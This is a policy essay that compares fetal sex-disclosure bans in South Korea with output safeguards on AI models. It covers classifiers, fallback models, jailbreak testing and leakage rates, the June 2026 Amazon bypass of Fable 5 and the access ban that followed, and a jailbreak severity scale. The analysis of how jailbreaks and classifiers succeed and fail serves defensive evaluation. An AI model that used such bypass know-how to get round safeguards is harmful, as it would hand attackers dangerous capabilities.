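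Family law seems to have followed changing attitudes as much as it led them. A 1989 reform gave daughters equal inheritance rights, but the *hoju* system, under which each family had a male head and the eldest son was first in line to succeed him, lasted until 2005. By then the share of women who insisted on a son had fallen from 48% to below one in five. Chung and Das Gupta found that industrialisation and city life undermined son preference even while public policy was meant to uphold the patriarchal family.

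The government had also used the media to change attitudes long before its campaign against sex selection. Family-planning posters of the 1970s and 1980s urged parents to stop at two children whether they had sons or daughters, and one showed a father happy with two girls. These campaigns came before surveys showed a fall in son preference, but so did most of the economic changes, and no study isolates the campaigns' effect.

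### The courts and the end of the ban

A father and an obstetrician challenged the ban before the Constitutional Court. The father's doctor had refused to tell him the sex of his child, and the obstetrician had lost the right to practise for disclosing fetal sex. On 31 July 2008 the court accepted that preventing sex-selective abortion was a legitimate aim, but objected to applying the ban throughout pregnancy. According to the Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on the Prohibition of Revealing the Sex of a Fetus* (2008), the majority reasoned that abortion was impossible in the latter half of pregnancy, so banning disclosure at that stage restricted parents and doctors without protecting the fetus.

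Three justices wanted to strike the ban down completely because the criminal law already punished abortion. Another justice would have kept it for the whole pregnancy, reasoning that some parents might still seek a late abortion. The majority declared the provision incompatible with the constitution but did not void it immediately, to avoid leaving a gap in the law. In December 2009 the legislature replaced it with a ban that lasted until the 32nd week of pregnancy.

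Until 2024, it was illegal to reveal a fetus's sex during the first 32 weeks of pregnancy, when nearly all parents who wanted a sex-selective abortion would need to know it. Several accounts, including Das Gupta's 2017 paper, nonetheless treat 2008 as the end of the ban. That paper observes that the sex ratio did not rise after 2008, but this cannot show what happens when a country lifts its ban, because disclosure in those weeks was still illegal.

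The court struck down the 32-week rule on 28 February 2024 by six votes to three. According to The Korea Times' *Fetus gender test ban before 32 weeks of pregnancy ruled unconstitutional*, it found the rule an unsuitable way to protect fetal life and an unnecessary restriction on parents' access to information. The rule lost its force immediately. On 2 December 2024 the National Assembly deleted it from the statute, with 280 votes in favour and six abstentions, as reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Pink?*

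It is unclear whether the sex ratio has changed since. South Korea has roughly 240,000 births a year, which gives its annual ratio a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, so a two-point rise should be visible within a year. A rise that large would be surprising, given that 62% of adults preferred daughters in a 2026 survey by the polling company Korea Research, according to the newspaper Edaily. The Korea Times' *Why Koreans increasingly prefer daughters over sons* (2026) reports that 29% would want a daughter even if they had no son, while only 2% would want a son even if they had no daughter. An unchanged ratio would be weak evidence about the effect of lifting a ban in a country such as India, where many parents still want sons.

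### Countries with fewer restrictions

A better test would be a country that had strong son preference and easy access to ultrasound, never banned disclosure, and then saw its sex ratio return to normal. Japan does not qualify, because its ratio never rose. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to Japanese families having become small before fetal sex tests arrived. That can only be part of the explanation, because families stayed small after the tests became available. Das Gupta argues more convincingly that son preference was mild to begin with, because daughters in pre-industrial Japan could inherit land or remain in their parents' home.

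Taiwan's sex ratio at birth rose, then fell from 110.7 boys per 100 girls in 2004 to 107.2 in 2025, according to the Taiwanese public broadcaster PTS. But Taiwan prohibits choosing a child's sex in fertility treatment, so it doesn't show what happens when demand for sons falls without any legal restriction.

### Measures that reduce demand

Governments have tried several ways to make daughters more valuable to their parents, and Das Gupta's 2017 paper reviews the evaluations. Studies in India found that people with access to television expressed less preference for sons than people without it. A study in Brazil found that women had fewer children in areas that received soap operas about small, successful families, which suggests that television can change what people do as well as what they say. Das Gupta found no evaluations of the large Indian and Chinese campaigns that directly encourage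 parents to value girls.

Legal reforms have helped girls within a few years. After India strengthened daughters' inheritance rights in 2005, girls received more schooling and were more likely to inherit land, and the daughters of women who had benefited gained even more. An earlier law that reserved a third of local political posts for women closed the gap in educational attainment between adolescent boys and girls. These gains were substantial, but they went to girls who were already born. In principle, equal inheritance could make a daughter less welcome to a family that wants to keep its land in the male line.

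Das Gupta reports an effect on the sex ratio at birth for only one of these measures, China's rural pensions. Parents with a pension depend less on a son in old age, and an evaluation of the programme's early stages found a measurable effect. Evaluations of two Indian programmes that paid parents for having daughters found them ineffective. Das Gupta argues that a payment large enough to offset the cost of raising an unwanted girl would be extremely expensive, and that compensating parents for a daughter implies that she is a burden.

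In her 2021 slides, Das Gupta describes the evidence for both bans and cash payments as limited. She credits pensions and equality laws with some effect, and calls mass media highly effective at changing behaviour. Her judgement about mass media draws on research into many kinds of behaviour, including contraception and voting. For sex-selective abortion, the evidence for media campaigns is not obviously stronger than the evidence for India's ban.

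### Whether a ban can buy time

Das Gupta concludes that governments would do better to change norms than to ban sex selection. Bans are expensive to enforce, determined parents evade them, and girls born because of a ban may grow up in families that did not want them. A change in norms lasts and improves the lives of girls and their mothers.

The best reply is that norms take decades to change, and a ban may prevent some abortions in the meantime. Suppose that demand for sex selection falls steadily to zero over *T* years, starting from *N* abortions a year. The total without any policy is *NT*/2. A ban that prevents a share *s* of them saves *sNT*/2, while a campaign that brings the end forward by *d* years saves *Nd*/2. The two are equally effective when

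*d* = *sT*

If demand would take 20 years to disappear and a ban prevents a quarter of the abortions (roughly what the Indian estimates imply), a campaign has to make demand disappear five years sooner to prevent as many. Either measure alone reduces the total from 10*N* to 7.5*N*, and both together reduce it to about 5.6*N*.

This calculation counts only births, so it leaves out the harm to girls and mothers in families that still want sons. It also assumes that a ban does not slow the change in norms. Das Gupta thinks a ban can slow that change indirectly, because governments that focus on the sex ratio at birth turn to bans and pay less attention to equality.

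The same penalties may deter more parents as norms change and demand for sons weakens. Parents who believe they must have a son will pay a high price for an illegal test, while parents who would merely like one may be put off by a modest cost or a small risk. This would fit South Korea, where the most determined parents could still obtain tests in 2002. In 2012, many women there still had a mild preference for sons, but the sex ratio at birth was normal. Chung and Das Gupta predicted in 2007 that ratios in China and India might start to fall before those countries became as developed as South Korea, because their governments were actively promoting new norms. Both countries' ratios have since improved, but both have also kept their bans.

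## How output safeguards on AI models work

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers processes every exchange, whereas inspectors are almost never in the room when a sonographer talks to a family. The company can check a request before the model answers, check the answer before the user sees it, and search stored conversations afterwards. Each check is sometimes wrong, so developers combine several, an approach the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. A request that gets past one check may still be stopped by the next.

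### One model, two products

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same weights, so any difference in their behaviour comes from the safeguards, which Anthropic relaxes for the vetted organisations that use Mythos. The two models also cost the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so customers have to qualify for Mythos and cannot get it by paying more.

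Security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another. The life-sciences programme relaxes only the biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, so an approved biologist still cannot use Mythos to write an exploit. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that business customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks their repair. In this case, Anthropic limits what the model is used for more than who uses it.

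Anthropic considered safeguards necessary because it judged that Mythos 5 without them could significantly help well-resourced attackers in biology and chemistry. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

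### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks Fable to write a program that exploits a flaw in a company's mail server. The user could be a thief or a tester the company hired to break in.

The model's own training offers some protection. Bengio and colleagues describe two common methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly. In adversarial training, the developer writes attacks and trains the model to refuse them. A model trained in these ways takes the whole conversation into account, so it can often tell a student asking about a famous computer worm from someone trying to build a new one.

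But the model cannot check what users tell it, for example if the thief claims to have the owner's permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that Mythos accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A model can therefore become worse at refusing from one version to the next while improving in other respects.

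Fable's classifiers add a second check covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, training a rival model on Claude's answers). A classifier only assesses requests and answers, so it does not have to be helpful as well as cautious. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company builds the biology classifier by writing rules about which content to block and which to allow, preparing training examples from those rules, and training the classifier on the examples. A classifier that reads the mail-server request can detect that it is for an exploit, but it cannot identify who sent it and must decide before the model has written anything.

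Classifiers check the model's answer as well as the request. This can catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. It helps less when the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, since a list of flaws in a mail server reads the same whether the owner or an attacker asked for it. Checking a single answer can also miss harm that comes from combining many answers. With the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests.

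In normal use, Fable notifies the user when it hands a blocked request to a weaker fallback model. Cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, but biology requests now go to Opus 5. The fallback model then relies on its own safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's tests of version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The handover gives attackers nothing new, since anyone can use the fallback model directly, but they can still get whatever that model will provide. When Anthropic upgraded the biology fallback, it improved the answers for harmful users as well as harmless ones.

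At launch, Anthropic also restricted some requests about building advanced AI and did not tell the user when it did so. These measures lowered the quality of the answers and affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic, according to a company description highlighted by the software developer Willison (2026). A hidden restriction gives attackers less feedback about what triggers it, but honest users can't tell whether the model failed or the company intervened, so they can't report false positives.

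### After the answer

Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days by default and uses it only for safety purposes. Its analysts can then look for patterns across many requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The group behind it received the maximum score of 100 on the company's risk scale, although dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many hacking techniques as the group's 30. The group differed from them because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. A classifier that judged each request alone could easily have missed that the requests were connected in this way.

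Retained records cannot be used to block an answer the model has already given, and some businesses do not want an outside company to store their data. Anthropic is therefore introducing a system in which customers keep the records on their own cloud servers. Automated monitoring still runs, but by default the customer's staff, not Anthropic's, carry out any human review. Until the system is ready, some customers can use the models without retention. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, they include members of the cybersecurity programme who already had such an arrangement. Anthropic has relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards for these members and has no stored traffic from them to review, so it relies heavily on the initial vetting.

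When analysts find misuse, Anthropic can ban the account, but this doesn't necessarily stop the person responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into a company and stole a key that let software send requests to an AI model on the company's account. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account in such a case would cut off the company, and the criminals could look for another key.

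### The safety margin

A classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer sets the threshold above which requests are blocked. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for requests the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

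In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** includes ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use** includes penetration testing and the development of exploits. The classifiers should block this too, although security professionals do it every day.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic wants to allow much of this but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin.
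- **Benign use** includes debugging, installing patches and responding to an attack. Any block here is likely to be a false positive.

The mail-server request is high-risk dual use. The hired tester, unlike the thief, has the owner's permission, but even a better classifier could not verify that from the text alone. Fable therefore blocks both requests, and the tester has to apply for verified access to Mythos.

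The margin also keeps some jailbreaks from reaching dangerous behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak: minor ones expose only behaviour inside the margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. A jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led to the suspension of both models in June 2026.

The margin was wider still in biology, so Fable 5 handed over most biology and chemistry requests at launch. Anthropic argued that legitimate and dangerous research can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to develop, and Anthropic preferred to release the model sooner for everyone outside biology. That was a reasonable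 trade for programmers, but doctors and students got worse answers.

The company has since narrowed the margin in several steps. The table gives the company's own figures, as reported by Pogorelec for version 5.2.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 goes on sale | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July | Retrained cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
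| August | Rewritten rules for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Version 5.1 allows users to search source code for flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| November | Version 5.2 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than version 5.1 |

If these figures are comparable, the two cybersecurity reductions together leave 16% of the earlier blocks (0.4 × 0.4), and the two biology reductions leave 9% (0.15 × 0.6). Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly reach Fable. After the August change, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

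A classifier may block fewer requests because it has become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or because the company has decided to allow more. Part of September's improvement came from Anthropic's decision to stop blocking requests to find flaws in source code. The number of blocks also does not measure how many harmful requests get through. A classifier that blocked nothing would have no false positives, but it would let every harmful request through. Anthropic maintains that version 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of 5.1, and the value of the change depends on whether that is true.

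The right margin also depends on how dangerous the model is, which is hard to measure. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having teams of experts use it on difficult biological tasks. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it, but graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

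### What one flag is worth

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false positives when harmful requests are rare. Let *h* be the share of sessions that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged sessions that are really harmful is

*hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, the classifier catches 99% of those, and it flags 5% of harmless sessions. Among 10 million sessions:

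- 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the classifier flags 499,995 of them.

Only 99 of the 500,094 flagged sessions, about 1 in 5,000, are harmful. The 5% is similar to the ceiling Anthropic gave at launch for all fallbacks. The other two numbers are assumptions, since no one knows how many sessions are harmful.

Catching every harmful session would barely change the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, because false positives would still outnumber true positives by 5,000 to 1. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise that share to about 1 in 500. Switching a flagged session to a weaker model is therefore a much better response than banning the account. If Anthropic banned every flagged account, it would lock out thousands of innocent users for each guilty one.

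Having people review every flag would also be impractical. At five minutes per session, reviewers would need almost 42,000 hours to find the 99 harmful sessions, or more than 400 hours for each. Suppose a second, more thorough classifier screens the flagged sessions first and passes on 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers would then see about 5,100 sessions, 94 of them harmful, and would need four and a half hours to find each harmful one. But this reduction depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes. If the second classifier reacts to the same words as the first, it will pass on many of the same harmless sessions.

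Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag, but weaker than they seem, because a security tester may trigger the classifier every working day. Analysts therefore have to read the account's traffic to judge what the user was trying to do, so the traffic must be stored.

### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the model blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic reported no successful jailbreaks on more realistic ones. The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because a real user who tried this often would risk a ban. A skilled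 human might still find methods that the automated attacker did not.

In a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked for specific tasks and no universal one. Each took roughly 500 hours of work on average, which would discourage a casual offender but not a government. An outside partner separately sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

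The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period. In the United States, the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original safeguards and the retrained ones, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both extremely strong. Both assessments can be right, because even the best available safeguard can fail against experts with enough time. Anthropic expects that nobody can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them on a large scale.

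For version 5.1, two outside organisations tested the cybersecurity safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the highest of five levels on a scale it has proposed. The scale takes into account how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how many tasks it works for. The finding does not rule out less serious jailbreaks.

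The number of attempts matters as much as the leakage rate of each one. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards of major models about half the time, in tests that developers ran on models released up to July 2025. Under this formula, that corresponds to a leakage rate of about 7% per attempt. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others. Bans still help by limiting *n*, the number of attempts, even when they cannot keep a person away for good.

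Strong safeguards also require more staff and reduce performance for users. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's published comparison of the 5.2 versions on a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. This second gap is too small to distinguish from chance, but the tests are too different to prove that the performance loss has shrunk.

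### OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's competitors use many of the same layers. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that all three companies described tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

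OpenAI also seems to offer a separate model for security work, since Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 lists GPT-6 Cyber under cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra under most other subjects. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a hacking test and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but each company used its own set of tasks, so the scores do not show which model is more capable. The table has no cybersecurity score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Such scores measure what a model can do for approved users. Comparing safeguards would require the same attackers to try the public versions.

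*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws on documents from four companies to examine 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. The basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use. Ansari concluded that they could work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability, but that none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to defeat the controls. The layers described here all depend on the cooperation of the company operating the model.

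### What developers have seen of misuse

Developers can study the misuse that their systems detect. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. More than two-thirds of these users sought help building malware or other tools. Only 6.5% used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into, but those users tended to have the highest risk scores.

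The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more ambitious, or the models may have become more useful to them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could also explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the figures do not describe all misuse of Claude.

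In September 2026, Anthropic published a second set of cases, on operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They ranged from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. The users had worked with Anthropic's less powerful models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case, of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards stopped determined attackers. Fable went on sale on 9 June and was unavailable for most of the rest of that month, so the public could use it for only about nine weeks of the nine-month period. Mythos was available only to selected organisations. Attackers may also have had little reason to try to get past Fable's classifiers when other models met their needs. One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations using the less powerful models. It used AI agents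 to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite it until they no longer did.

The number of misuse cases recorded for each model could also depend on how cases are counted. If an attacker sends a request to Fable and a classifier passes it to Opus 4.8, a count based on the model that answered would record misuse of Opus. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuse is.

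A more basic limit of a company's own detection is that it misses users who get past the classifiers and whose stored traffic looks ordinary. India's enforcement figures have the same weakness, since they leave out violations that nobody detected. Anthropic can search every conversation it keeps, which gives it a much better view than an Indian inspector has, but it can't see what users do with the answers or what they ask other companies' models.

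## When a bypass led to a ban on access: Fable 5 in June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. The US government responded by restricting who could use the models, and by Friday night Anthropic had withdrawn both.

### From release to recall

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing the new model and reported the bypass to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described it to White House officials, who referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the bypass came up on a call arranged for another purpose. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who said Amazon was responding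 to the administration's request for feedback.

On Friday senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged the company to fix the bypass or withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow and the safeguards sound. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, abroad or inside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Both models were offline by 10 pm, and the company's other models stayed available.

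Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected trusted partners to use Mythos 5. There were more than 100 of them, all American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

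### What the bypass produced

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration Anthropic had seen identified a few minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this.

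Anthropic tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, could all find the same flaws that Fable did. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's published comparison is good evidence that an attacker could have obtained the answers in Amazon's report elsewhere, but it covers only the flaws in that report. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. The same technique might also get Fable to search another program, where it could find flaws that weaker models would miss.

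### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. It cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Export lawyers call this diversion, which concerns who obtains a technology more than how well a safeguard works.

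Officials gave reporters several reasons. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA) about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic put a consumer product ahead of safety. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), which quotes him, also mentions suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

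The government and Anthropic had already disagreed about access to an earlier version of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale.

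In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered even Fable's original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the department worried less about Fable's safeguards than about who was using Mythos.

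That would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, even though its approved users did not need to bypass Fable's cybersecurity classifiers.

### From a safeguard on answers to a ban on users

An output safeguard had failed at one point, and the state responded by restricting everyone's access. When an Indian authority catches a clinic disclosing fetal sex, it can seal that clinic's scanner. The June order was broader, as if the authority had sealed every scanner of the same make.

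The order was broad because it relied on American export rules, which count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Lutnick's letter extended this idea to the use of an online service. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models never leave the United States, and only access to their abilities crosses the border. Mayer Brown notes that the department had concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground".

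Nationality is also a poor indicator of intent. If Anthropic could have enforced the order as written, it would have shut out a security engineer at a Canadian hospital and kept serving an American criminal. In practice, the suspension stopped all use of the two models, both legitimate use and misuse. Anderljung and Hazell's formula divides the share of misuses stopped by the share of legitimate uses stopped, so the suspension scores 1, the same as banning half the users at random would.

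The formula also compares how much each side loses. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers had obtained lost almost nothing, because Kimi K2.7 could supply it, while a programmer lost everything else Fable could do. The comparison favours the order only if attackers were likely to find a new bypass that gave them abilities no other model had.

The order also shut out the cyber defenders Mythos was meant to help, and even those on Lutnick's list lost access for two weeks. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent that American models could not do defensive research. That overstates it, since Opus 4.8 and its competitors stayed on sale.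 But the order had followed from a request to fix flaws in code, which is defensive work.

Many companies had also built Fable into their own software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such a company might have to determine the nationality of every employee and contractor whose tools send requests to the model, even indirectly.

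Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the government had restricted access to the models. It could name trusted organisations in an annex to a letter and allow them and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It could not do that for Fable 5, which by Anthropic's count was available to hundreds of millions of people. Partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June.

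### The settlement

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that answers in the remaining cases may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to this known technique and doesn't measure how often a new one would get through.

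Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It offered staff and computing power for the tests and agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from Lutnick that tied the withdrawal of the controls to commitments of this kind. The letter also reserved the right to reimpose the controls, so the access restriction remained a threat.

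The terms gave other developers little guidance. On 18 June, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) had asked the Commerce Department how it distinguished between advanced models and how it evaluated them. In August, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) described the settlement as negotiated "outside of public view".

### How serious was the bypass?

During the dispute, the two sides had no shared measure of how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software.

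The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four criteria, and the total determines a provisional level. The reviewer may then raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. The last column of the table applies the criteria to the Amazon technique, using Anthropic's definitions and account of the events.

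| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including weaker AI models. Work at the level of an expert scores highest. | Zero, if weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth of capability gain | It works on many targets or kinds of attack. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero. | Above zero but probably low, because it found several flaws through one kind of task |
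| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique needs little effort, and little skill with language models, to turn it into a working attack. | Uncertain, because the request was simple but produced only one demonstration of an exploit |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores zero. | Uncertain, because Amazon found it within two days of the release but reported it privately |

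A bypass that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to two models being taken off the market for most of June gets that rating.

That rating is right if the reviewer counts only the answers in Amazon's report. But Anthropic's rules are meant to keep Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. If the technique would have worked on those flaws too, the gain was above zero and the other three criteria apply. Finding out would require testing the technique on harder code.

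A jailbreak's rating can also fall over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding whether to block one model, since blocking it achieves little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But it also lets each developer point to what other developers' models can already do, so none has to take responsibility as the capabilities they all offer increase.

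Anthropic designed the scale after the event, which ranks at the bottom of it on Anthropic's own account of the facts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but object that developers still grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate what they find. They propose an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected company. They also give Anthropic credit for a new reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which is unpaid but does not require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws.

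Anthropic used the scale in its safety report on version 5.1, but in late November it still called the scale an early draft on its website, and no other developer appears to have adopted it. Version 5.1 lets Fable's users search source code for flaws, so much of what Amazon's researchers needed a jailbreak to obtain is now available without one.

### The case for the order and the case against it

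Only Fable's safeguards kept Mythos's dangerous abilities out of the public's reach. When outsiders got past one within two days, officials could not tell in an afternoon whether the bypass was narrow. Waiting also risked letting an attacker obtain a list of unknown software flaws, which nobody could take back, whereas the government could later lift a suspension.

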